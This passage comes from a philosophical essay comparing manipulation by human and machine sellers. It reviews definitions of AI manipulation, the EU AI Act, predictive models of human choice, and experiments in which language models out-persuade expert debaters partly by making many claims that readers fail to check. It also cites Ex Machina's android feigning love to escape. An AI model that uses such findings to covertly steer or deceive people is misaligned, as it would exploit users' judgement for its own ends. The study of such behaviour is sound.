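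In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) changed "carelessness" to "indifference", because "careless" suggested someone lazy, and manipulators like Iago plan with great care. He also stopped requiring an intention. In his revised account, an influence is purposeful if its function explains it. For example, some websites make subscriptions hard to cancel, and the function of this design is to keep subscribers from leaving. A purposeful influence is manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method. By this definition, a recommender that maximises viewing time is manipulative, whatever its designers intended.

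The appeal to function rules out the mud much as Pepp and colleagues' second condition does. The two accounts differ over the politician with the sound arguments. She manipulates her voters on Klenk's account, but not on Pepp and colleagues' account, because her arguments engage the voters' reason.

Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them. He wrote that most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone what a reason is. That argument looks weaker now that a language model can explain why a leak sensor suits one kitchen and would be wasted in another. A seller that can give reasons may still be indifferent to them, if it gives them only when they help make a sale. But a developer could reward the machine for how well customers understood their options, and the aim of revealing reasons would then partly explain what it wrote.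 Indifference would therefore result from how a seller was trained or paid, and would not distinguish machines from people.

Klenk also raises a deeper difficulty for his own view in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He is no longer sure whether technology, if it cannot care about our reasons, is manipulative for that very reason or is not the kind of thing that can be manipulative or non-manipulative. We don't call a thermostat indifferent to the reasons of the people in the room, because it could never have taken those reasons into account. If the machine seller is like the thermostat in this respect, only the human seller is indifferent.

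### Othello and the cyborg

In the same work, Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour, which is what an influencer does, from manipulated behaviour, which is what the target does as a result. On his account, behaviour, including beliefs and emotions, is manipulated when an injustice explains it. Iago violates Othello's rights, and this explains why Othello believes that Desdemona is unfaithful and kills her. If Othello had come to the same belief because of a bad dream, the killing would have been just as terrible, but nobody would have manipulated him into it.

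An injustice can partly cause someone's behaviour without explaining it in the way Klenk requires. He borrows an example from David Enoch, in which a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar with almost nothing in it but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and develops a passion for it. Her passion is not manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice, for instance if a snowstorm had trapped her there.

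Klenk then imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. He compares this Iago to Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina* who feigns love for an engineer so that he will help her escape. Klenk argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would seem to be the same in both versions. If he is right, the buyer's decision to pay for the leak sensor is manipulated in both sales or in neither.

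Klenk also thinks injustice can explain why people disagree about what manipulation is. In an unpublished experiment, he and two colleagues showed people short descriptions of standard cases, including Othello's. The participants recognised these as manipulation but disagreed about whether the target had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Klenk suggests they were all responding to an injustice. But injustice was not one of the four options, so the experiment gives his suggestion little direct support.

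Klenk's definition is also too broad as it stands. If a man hands over his wallet because a robber points a gun at him, an injustice explains the man's action, but this is coercion rather than manipulation. In Klenk's own example, a city's low underpasses keep some citizens from reaching a public beach. He concludes that the architecture manipulates them, but such an underpass is more like a locked gate than a sales talk.

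### Injustice without anyone to commit it

It is hard to see how a machine could do someone an injustice if no norms apply to it. Klenk himself relies on norms when he discusses a chess game in which Iago makes Othello expect an attack on the wrong side of the board. He denies that this is manipulation, because no norm within the game requires Iago to care whether Othello sees his reasons. But if no norm requires anything of a machine, it seems a machine cannot manipulate anyone by violating one.

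Klenk can answer that an injustice can occur without anyone committing it. He cites Miranda Fricker's account of people who cannot make sense of an experience because their society lacks adequate words for it. Women in the 1970s had difficulty communicating their experiences of sexual harassment for this reason, though no particular person committed this injustice against them. But such an injustice still arises among people who owe each other fair treatment. We would need a machine with no people behind it to find out whether a machine alone could be the source of one.

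In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes a case in which neuroscientists control the brain of a man called Plum so that he reasons his way to committing a murder. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not morally responsible. To argue that this isn't because other people are using Plum, he replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed spontaneously and has no intelligent designer. He maintains that Plum is still not responsible. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) examines the views of other philosophers, who hold that being subject to another agent's will makes a significant difference to freedom and responsibility.

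Pereboom's example concerns whether Plum is to blame for what he does under the drastic kind of manipulation discussed in the free-will debate. It does not show that the machine manipulates him in the ordinary sense, since a brain tumour might also excuse him without manipulating him.

A machine of this sort is still a useful test of Klenk's account. Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and assembles a device that speaks Iago's lines, and Othello believes them. If it does not matter what Iago is, the device should manipulate Othello's beliefs as much as the cyborg did. But nobody built the device or sent it to him, and it has no duty to him. Klenk could say that Othello is entitled to the truth and that any source of false beliefs violates this entitlement, but then a bad dream would too. If only those with a duty to Othello can violate it, the device has done him no injustice.

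Pepp and colleagues' account gives a clearer result. The device does not manipulate Othello at first, because it speaks its lines by chance. It would start manipulating him if it could hear his replies and kept repeating whatever made him more suspicious.

The machine seller differs from the scrapyard device because people built it and put it to work. The shop owes its customers fair treatment, and may have treated the buyer unjustly by using a seller that frightens people. That injustice could explain her purchase even if the machine has no duties. Klenk's account can therefore treat her decision as manipulated in both sales, but this does not imply that the machine wronged her.

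### Intent that researchers can measure

AI researchers who want to prevent manipulation need definitions they can apply to a system without first settling whether it has a mind. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt, Weidinger and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation by benefit to the agent instead of by intention. On this definition, a language agent manipulates a person if the person responds to its message in a way that benefits the agent, and does so because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure.

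Carroll, Chan, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, harm and covertness. They call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The phrase "as if" means that the definition concerns the system's behavior, regardless of its internal workings. Because the definition requires covertness, it excludes Mike's guilt trip and perhaps the advertisements that Zaire understands.

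*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2024) defines intention more exactly. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is one of its reasons for acting as it does. The outcome counts as a reason when some other action would serve the agent at least as well if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

In the earlier example, a seller that ignored the buyer's interest sent the emotional message, which was worth 30 to it, rather than the candid one, which was worth 20. Suppose that the buyer's fear accounts for the whole difference in sales, and that she will be frightened whichever message she receives. The candid message is then worth 30 as well, and the seller has no reason to prefer the emotional one. By this test, the seller intended to frighten her when it sent the emotional message.

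Another seller might ask about the floor to find out whether it could bear a heavy machine. Even if she were certain to be frightened anyway, he would still need to ask, so by the same test her fear is a side effect.

Researchers can repeat a conversation with a program a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which is impossible with a human salesperson. Intent of this kind may therefore be easier to establish in a machine than in a person. But a thermostat also has this kind of intent, since there would be no reason for it to switch on the heating if the room were going to be warm anyway. Someone who agrees with Baron can reply that the test identifies the purpose of a system's behaviour, and that a guilty mind requires more.

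### Objective and effect in the EU's AI Act

Legislators have had to decide how much intention to require as well. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some uses of AI altogether. One prohibition covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion has to meet three further conditions:

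- It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Because the effect is enough, a regulator does not have to prove that anyone aimed to distort people's behaviour. According to the Act's preamble, the companies that supply or use the system also need not have intended the harm. Intention still matters for techniques that are not subliminal, which must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. It is debatable whose purpose counts when a system has discovered a tactic by itself.

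This prohibition probably would not cover the washing-machine shop, since buying an unnecessary leak sensor is hardly a significant harm. The EU's general rules on unfair commercial practices are more relevant. They apply to the shop whether it uses a human or a machine to sell, and the AI Act's wording about distorted behaviour closely follows theirs.

### How the accounts classify the two sellers

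The table assumes that both sellers return to the ruined floor because doing so produces sales.

| Account | Does the human seller manipulate? | Does the machine seller manipulate? | Does the streak of mud manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Manne: an aim, perhaps unconscious, with too little concern for the target | Yes | Only if it has aims of the kind people have | No |
| Barnhill and Wood: influence that damages the target's state of mind or decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless one adds a further condition |
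| Pepp and colleagues: influence that bypasses reason and is there partly because it does so | Yes | Yes | No |
| Klenk on indifference: purposeful influence not explained by an aim to reveal reasons | Yes | Yes, if something that cannot care about reasons can count as indifferent | No |
| Ward and colleagues' test of intent, added to an influence that distorts the target's choice | Yes | Yes | No |

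Klenk's account of manipulated behaviour classifies the buyer's decision rather than the seller, so it does not fit in the table. It classifies her decision the same way in both sales as long as an injustice, perhaps committed by the shop, explains the decision in each.

Baron and Manne therefore give the kind view its best support. If their requirement is right and the machine has no mind, the machine lacks something that changes how we should classify the sale. Barnhill's and Wood's accounts support the degree view, but in their simplest form they put the mud in the same class as the sellers. Pepp and colleagues' account avoids this and still classifies the sellers together, so it is the most promising one for a defender of the degree view.

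Their account also covers a case missing from the earlier comparison between Jones, who deliberately bumps his rival out of a subway car, and a lurch of the train that has the same result. If the machine has no intentions, its remarks about the floor are unlike Jones's shove, but they are not an accident like the lurch either. A seller that learns from its sales will bring up the floor more often because the buyer paid for the sensor, whereas the train will not lurch more often because the rival missed his interview. The next customer with a leak has the same reason to be wary of the machine as of a human seller who has learned to do the same.

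## What better prediction adds, and whether enough of it changes the kind of interaction

In the comparison so far, the two sellers have mostly sent the same words, which hides the machine's most obvious advantage. A machine that has talked to a million customers may predict far better than any human which remark will make a particular customer buy. On the degree view, greater accuracy only increases sales. A defender of the kind view may reply that at some level of accuracy the buyer stops making her own choice, so dealing with the machine is no longer like dealing with a salesperson.

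### Forecasting a choice and controlling it

The buyer's neighbour can predict that she will walk her dog at seven tomorrow morning, because she does so every day. This forecast gives him no control over her. To change when she goes out, he would need to know how she would respond to something he did, such as telling her that it was going to rain at seven. Control depends on conditional predictions of this sort, which are about what someone would do if approached in a certain way.

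The expected-utility model already includes conditional predictions, in its term *P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ)*. Burr and colleagues describe the steering agent as betting on the outcomes of its own actions, since it can predict them only with some probability.

Accurate forecasts can even lead a seller to contact the wrong people. A shop with time to phone a hundred people might pick the hundred most likely to buy a washing machine this month, but many of them would buy one without the call. The shop would do better to phone people who are less likely to buy but whom a call would persuade, and a forecast of who will buy does not identify them.

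Sales records have a similar weakness. Suppose that 40 per cent of the customers who heard about the leak sensor bought it, against 10 per cent of the others. If the staff mentioned it only to people whose last machine had leaked, many of those people might have asked for a sensor anyway. The usual remedy is an experiment: the shop mentions the sensor to some customers at random and compares the results. Burr and colleagues cite Google, which chose among 41 shades of blue for its web links by testing them on samples of users. They also describe bandit algorithms, which mostly use whatever has worked best so far but sometimes try something else. A seller that runs on such an algorithm learns how customers respond to its own actions. Human salespeople experiment too, but a busy website can try in a morning what might take one of them a year.

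A forecast can still be worth money without giving any control over the person it is about. A seller who can tell that a customer will buy today with or without a discount has no reason to offer her one. She pays more than she might have, although the seller has not changed her mind about anything.

### What a better guess is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a seller gains by judging people better. The numbers are invented. A seller can make two appeals, one about running costs and one about safety. For each customer one of them is the right appeal and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while the wrong one succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the seller picks the right appeal with probability *p*, its chance of a sale is:

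0.3p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.2p

| How often the seller picks the right appeal | Sales per thousand customers |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 200 |
| 70% | 240 |
| 90% | 280 |
| 100% | 300 |

Each improvement of ten percentage points in accuracy adds 20 sales per thousand, wherever the seller starts. A seller with perfect judgement sells 50 per cent more than one that tosses a coin. That difference could decide which of two shops stays in business, but sales rise steadily all the way to 100 per cent accuracy, with no jump that might mark a new kind of interaction.

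The ceiling is 30 per cent because that is how often the right appeal works. If the right appeal worked 21 per cent of the time and the wrong one 19 per cent, perfect prediction would raise sales only from 200 per thousand to 210. Better prediction raises sales to the extent that people differ in what persuades them and the seller has an appeal that will persuade them.

In this example, a seller with perfect judgement knows which appeal suits each customer better, but not whether she will buy. A seller that also knew how every customer would respond to each appeal could do somewhat better, because it could use the generally weaker appeal on the few people who would accept only that one. It could win over at most 400 customers in a thousand, if the 300 who would accept the right appeal and the 100 who would accept the wrong one were all different people. The other 600 would refuse both appeals,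 and knowing this in advance would not help the seller change their answers.

A machine that writes a new message for each customer may also find one that works 60 per cent of the time, which would be worth far more than perfect judgement about the two old appeals. But a human who learned that message could send it too.

### Asking again

Persistence can make up for poor judgement. The seller that tosses a coin succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 36 per cent in two attempts, 49 per cent in three (1 − 0.8³) and 99 per cent in 20. Even two attempts give it a better chance than one attempt by the seller that always picks the right appeal.

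Independence is unrealistic when a seller keeps approaching the same person, because each refusal is evidence that she is hard to persuade. Suppose half the customers would never buy, and the other half would agree to each request with a probability of 0.4. The average success rate for a first attempt is still 20 per cent, but three attempts now succeed with only 39 per cent of customers, and further attempts can never raise that above half. Repeated requests also annoy people, who may block the sender. In other cases, assuming independence understates the effect of persistence, because the seller learns from each refusal or the other person gives in from exhaustion, as parents do when a teenager keeps asking for a phone.

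The figure of 99 per cent is more realistic for a seller that approaches twenty strangers and needs only one to agree. It will almost certainly find a buyer, though the chance that any given stranger agrees is still only one in five. A fraudster who needs one victim could therefore gain a great deal from a machine that can keep approaching people without rest, even if it judged them no better than he does.

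### From reading emotions to restricting autonomy

Farina (2026), in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, offers an argument that might support a threshold. She is concerned with machines that can recognise what a person is feeling and predict what that person does in such a state. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Suitably designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
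2. Emotion influences practical deliberation, by which she means the ability to reflect on one's own motives and evaluate them.
3. Such systems can therefore interfere with practical deliberation.
4. Practical deliberation is what justifies calling someone an autonomous agent.
5. Such systems can therefore restrict people's autonomy.

She defends the second step on two views of emotion. On the stronger view, a moral judgement is a feeling that people look for reasons to justify afterwards, so anyone who controls the feeling controls the judgement. On the weaker view, emotions make people aware of what they value, so anyone who controls their emotions can influence which goals and values they come to accept as their own.

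Her main example shows how prediction turns into control. A recommender's task is to keep a man on a platform. An article once made him angry, he posted a comment that started a row, and he stayed to follow the row. The recommender now predicts that a similar article would anger him and that he would stay if he were angry. It can bring about the behaviour it has predicted by showing him such an article.

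Each link in this chain may fail. If the article angers him 70 per cent of the time, and anger keeps him on the platform 60 per cent of the time, the plan works 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Better emotion recognition would raise these figures gradually.

Farina's argument does not draw a line between machines that know too little about us and machines that know too much, although her title suggests one. She writes that influence on emotions "admits degrees", and allows in a note that today's imperfect tools may already make some manipulation possible. She separates manipulation from harmless influence using Klenk's idea that the target of manipulation suffers an injustice, for instance because the influencer conceals its reasons. By that standard, the accuracy of a machine's predictions affects how often manipulation succeeds but doesn't make the influence manipulative. A recommender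 that predicts its user's behavior poorly and hides its purpose manipulates him whenever it succeeds in influencing him, while a very accurate one that he has asked to warn him about his temper does not.

Farina considers the objection that people keep some autonomy as long as nobody forces them to act. She replies that surroundings reduce people's freedom more than they realise, and cites experiments such as Stanley Milgram's, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. But the experimenter who told them to carry on was human. Her premises would also apply to a husband who knows exactly which remark will make his wife lose her temper. The argument is a good reason to worry about skilled influence on emotions, whether a person or a machine exerts it.

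### When only one side can predict the other

Perhaps the interaction changes because the machine can predict the buyer better than she can predict it. She can guess a good deal about a human seller. She may have worked on commission herself, and she knows that a blunt question about his would embarrass him. But she may have no idea how the machine will respond if she says "I can't afford that". It could offer her a discount or give her another ten minutes of sales talk.

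Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an effective agent must be able to predict what its actions will lead to. In a society full of superhuman AI systems, they expect people to lose the ability to predict what those systems will bring about, while the systems may become very good at predicting people.

The game of matching pennies shows what such an advantage is worth. Each of two players secretly chooses heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins the other's coin, and if they differ, she loses her own. Suppose she can predict the other player's choice with accuracy *q*. She wins one coin with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*, so on average she gains:

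q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

At *q* = 0.5 she gains nothing. At 0.6 she gains 20 coins in a hundred rounds, at 0.9 she gains 80, and at 1 she wins every round. Once she predicts better than chance, her profit rises in a straight line with *q*. She makes this profit by forecasting alone, without influencing the other player.

The other player can defend himself completely by tossing the coin instead of choosing a side. No opponent can then guess right more than half the time unless they can predict the toss itself. He doesn't have to understand how she makes her predictions or be good at predicting her.

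This defence works less well in a shop. A buyer who tossed a coin to decide on the leak sensor would be hard to predict but would often choose badly. The seller also has to learn something about what she wants to find a machine that suits her, so the two are not pure opponents. She would do better to fix a budget before the conversation, or to make it a rule never to buy on the same day. Either commitment makes her easier to predict but also protects her. If she will not spend more than 400 pounds whatever the seller tells her, it cannot use prediction to find a story that would make her spend 600.

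### Giving a human the same power

We can test whether prediction separates machines from people by giving a person the machine's predictions. Imagine that the human seller wears glasses that show her, for each sentence she might say, how likely this customer is to buy after hearing it. She still chooses her own words, unlike the man who types whatever the software suggests. If it is unfair for the machine to use such predictions on a frightened customer, it is surely just as unfair for her.

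The transfer also works in the other direction. Suppose the machine seller loses its data and can judge customers no better than a new sales assistant can. People could no longer object that it knows them uncannily well, but they could still object that it feels nothing and cannot answer for what it does, so those two objections do not depend on its skill at prediction.

One-sided prediction also happens between humans, as with adults and children. A shopkeeper puts sweets beside the till at the eye level of a four-year-old. He knows that a tired child at the front of the queue will ask for them, and the child has no idea why they are there. Many parents think this is unfair. But the child's father may use the same sort of knowledge an hour later, when he promises her a story because he knows it will get her upstairs without a fight, and hardly anyone would object. The gap in predictive power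 is about as large in both cases, but the father uses it for the child's benefit and the shopkeeper uses it against her interests.

A defender of the kind view could reply that a large enough gap between the parties deserves special treatment, whatever the stronger party uses it for. The law treats some gaps this way. In many countries a child can cancel most contracts, however honest the other party was, and the rule stops applying on a particular birthday even though judgement develops gradually. Lawmakers could set a similar limit on how precisely a seller may profile its customers. But that limit would separate fair dealings from unfair ones, and both humans and machines could fall on either side of it.

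More power would change the nature of the interaction at one point, if a seller had a message that no customer could refuse. Sending it would be closer to reprogramming the customer than to selling to her. This would be one of Adler's differences in kind that grow out of a difference of degree. Prediction alone cannot give a seller such a message, because it can only help him choose the best of the messages that exist. If such a message did exist, it would have the same effect on the customer when a human sent it.

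### Perfect prediction

Even a perfect predictor might fail to predict a person determined to prove it wrong. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) begins with predictions that become known to the people they are about. For example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver because of his terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects him to have another accident, so he takes more care and never does.

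Scriven argues that a person can sometimes falsify a prediction even when it is kept secret from her. He imagines someone who wants above all to falsify the prediction, knows all the information that the predictor has about her, and can work out what follows from it before she must choose. If the information implied that she would turn left, she could work this out and turn right. So the information either implies something false about her choice or implies nothing about it. He concludes that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

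Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the two parties, whom they call the predictor and the avoider, can both do all the computing they need. They call this the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to believe it. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, which depends on her own calculations, and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's calculations. How much computing each needs therefore depends on how much the other does.

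An invented example shows how the premise could be false. Suppose each side needs at least one hour more computing time than the other to succeed. A predictor with eleven hours can predict an avoider with ten, but an avoider with twelve can escape that predictor. The two sides can't both have enough time, because each would need more than the other. So for every avoider there could be a predictor who succeeds, and for every predictor there could be an avoider who escapes. This does not imply that a single avoider could escape every predictor, which is what Scriven needs.

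Scriven might give the avoider unlimited computing time, but Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have it too. Neither would stop before finishing, and they cannot both finish if the Compatibility Premise is false, so both would have to calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson deny that this is possible even in principle.

If they are right, the result of the contest depends on which side can do more computing. One extra hour of computing can make a predictable person unpredictable, so here a difference of degree has an abrupt effect. But the effect is the same whatever the two sides are made of, and Scriven applies his argument to a computer programmed to defy predictions.

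None of this helps the woman buying a washing machine much. She doesn't know what information the seller has about her, couldn't repeat its calculations, and isn't interested in proving it wrong. Scriven points out that if she chose at random among *n* options, the predictor's chance of being right would fall to 1 in *n*. Lewis and Richardson add that a random choice makes her only as unpredictable as the device she uses to make it, so it does not support Scriven's stronger claim.

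Even if the seller can predict her perfectly, she may still be free. *Agency engineering*, a post on an AI safety forum, says that Thomas Aquinas asked in the thirteenth century whether people can be free if God already knows what they will do, and answered that they can, mostly because his God had no interest in interfering with their actions. This summary is loose, since Aquinas relied more on the idea that God sees all times at once, but the distinction between knowing and interfering is useful. If a friend correctly writes down what you will order for dinner and seals the note in an envelope, you still read the menu and choose between the fish and the lamb, and the note doesn't affect your choice.

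One reader of the post objects that perfect prediction is possible only in a universe where earlier causes determine everything, and that determinism, rather than the predictor, would then take away our freedom. Scriven would question the first claim, because he allows for an imaginary prophet who foresees even random events. The second claim seems right. If the way the universe works makes the buyer unfree, she was already unfree before the seller learned anything about her, and the same is true of customers who deal with human sellers.

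Mitelut and colleagues describe brain-scanning studies in which researchers could predict, several seconds ahead and better than chance, which hand a person would use to press a button. Such a forecast doesn't interfere with the choice or reveal what would have made the person use the other hand. A machine seller does interfere once it chooses its words according to how the buyer would respond to them, and one can then ask whether it deceives, frightens or helps her, just as one would with a human seller.

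### How well models predict people now

Current models are far from predicting people's choices perfectly. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices, for instance between slot machines whose payouts they had to discover by playing. They used 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment for training and the rest for testing. In the tests, they gave Centaur a record of what a person had done so far, and it assigned a probability to each possible next choice.

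The researchers scored Centaur by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 per cent (*e*⁻⁰·⁴⁴ is about 0.64), against 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur also did better than the other models when the researchers changed the story around a task, from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third slot machine to a game with two.

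Centaur's training data did not follow the same people across experiments, so the model learned more about people in general than about how one individual behaves in different situations. To fill this gap, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, who each did several of twelve tasks. They trained a model to use a person's behaviour in one task to predict their behaviour in another. For example, it might use someone's gambling choices to predict how they would share money.

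When the evidence came from a different category of task, the new model did only slightly better than Centaur. It gave people's real choices in social tasks a typical probability of about 31 per cent, by the same conversion, against 30 per cent for Centaur. In tasks about risk and delay, the figures were 49 and 45 per cent, and an off-the-shelf language model with no such training reached 48. The improvement depended on giving the model the right person's earlier behaviour, so people carry some detectable habits from one task to another. But a seller who knew how a customer gambles would learn only a little about how she shares with others.

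Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, used more varied evidence. Their model, Chiron, reads some of a person's questionnaire answers, essays or online posts and predicts answers that the researchers have held back. From someone's views on family and work, it might have to predict how far he thinks cheating on taxes can be justified. Across 29 areas of behaviour, it was right 50.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 per cent for leading general-purpose language models. Its estimates of people's psychological traits had a correlation of 0.39 with what they reported about themselves, so the estimates accounted for about 15 per cent of the differences between people.

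These results are mostly forecasts. Chiron also makes conditional predictions, but about groups rather than individuals. Ye and colleagues asked it how participants' answers would differ between versions of 15 social science experiments that it had not seen in training. It predicted the direction of the difference correctly 90.5 per cent of the time. Its average error in the size of the difference was 0.224 standard deviations, against at least 1.254 for the general-purpose models, which greatly exaggerated how strongly people respond. Psychologists call a difference of 0.2 small, so Chiron's average error was as large as a small effect. Group predictions also leave individual responses uncertain, since a seller who knows that frightened customers buy more on average still does not know whether a particular customer will.

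The results also count against one proposal for a threshold. Mitelut and colleagues suggest testing human agency by having a machine predict a person's future choices. Above a certain accuracy, for example 30 per cent, one could say that the machine pre-empts the person's agency. Chiron passes that mark on questionnaires, but it predicted the answers after people had given them, so its predictions took no control away from them. A fixed percentage is also a poor measure because some choices are much easier to predict than others. A coin toss correctly predicts a choice between two options half the time, and anyone can predict that the buyer will put her shoes on before she leaves the house.

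Several critics doubt that Centaur shows how people think. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating its predictive success as a sign that it works like a human mind. Science (2025) reported scepticism from cognitive scientists, who pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and react at superhuman speed. A seller can use a model's predictions even if it doesn't reach them the way customers make decisions, but such a model may fail when a customer faces a situation unlike those in its training data.

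Human sellers could use such models too. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models trained on the same data as Centaur with as few as 135 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Smaller models may be less reliable, and Binz and colleagues found that a reduced version of Centaur performed less well on unfamiliar experiments. Even so, a human seller could get a machine's advice about the customer in front of her from a phone, without special glasses.

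## Experiments that compare human and machine persuaders

Researchers can also compare people and machines by having both try to change someone's mind and measuring how far each succeeds. If machines differ from people only in degree, the same means should work for both, the machine should do better where it has more of them, and its lead should disappear if researchers remove the extra means. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists several advantages a machine might have. It can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, it never tires, and it has no reputation to lose. A politician with speechwriters has the first advantage to some extent, and a man who sells fake tickets under a false name has the third.

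The view that machines differ in kind from human agents often leads to no prediction about these experiments, because whether a writer can mean the words or answer for them need not change their effect on the reader. On some versions of the view, though, people respond to a persuader's goodwill or to somebody taking responsibility for a claim, so the same message should affect them differently once they learn that a machine wrote it.

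### Debaters and canvassers against language models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with unusually skilled human persuaders. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or a machine for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or a machine. The machines were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information.

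| Human persuaders | Who they were | Points gained over the control group | The machines' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online workers, representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 online workers in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 such conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
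| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The machines were still more persuasive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for their lead (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 3.1 to 6.1 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a machine, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

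A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude raised it by 21p, a difference of 14.7p (confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

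Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the machines' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the machines nor the humans had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

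The paper is a preprint, which does not require peer review. Most of the transcripts are private under a policy of AISI, where several of the researchers work, so outsiders can repeat the statistics but cannot check how software analysed most of the conversations. The participants were paid survey-takers who had chosen to take part, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than signing up to a monthly payment. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner's reply arrived, which may have slowed them down. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might have done better than debaters.

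### Slowing the machine to human speed

Speed mattered a great deal. An elite debater's replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap, first by inviting 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the machine, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the machine would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote somewhat longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. They were 6.0 points behind the machines in the same experiment before the coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

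The researchers also held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The models' lead over the coached debaters then fell from 4.1 points to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), as we would expect if machines and human persuaders differ only in degree. The restriction changed length and pace together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Even with this restriction, the models were level with some of the best debaters in the world after those debaters had studied their methods.

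The content of the extra words seems to have mattered more than their number. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with machines, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Each doubling of the number of claims went with roughly the same gain. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between human and machine persuaders. These are associations, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways, but the results don't show a point at which the machine's influence starts to work differently.

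Participants were bad at noticing when claims were false. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

That makes it hard to say whether the machines were using rational persuasion or manipulation. Someone who reads 37 claims may find that one of them answers her main doubt, and so change her mind for a reason. Or she may be unable to weigh so many and conclude that a side with so much to say must be right, in which case the number of claims has bypassed her judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish these explanations. But the number of claims also predicted success among the human persuaders, so the same classification may apply to humans and machines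 alike.

### How much tailoring adds

If machines persuade people because they know each person better, a profile of the target should help them a good deal. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They tried three methods of tailoring. The first gave the model the participant's initial rating and her explanation of it. The other two added nine facts, such as her age, gender and party. One used all this information to train the model, and the other used it to help choose the model's replies.

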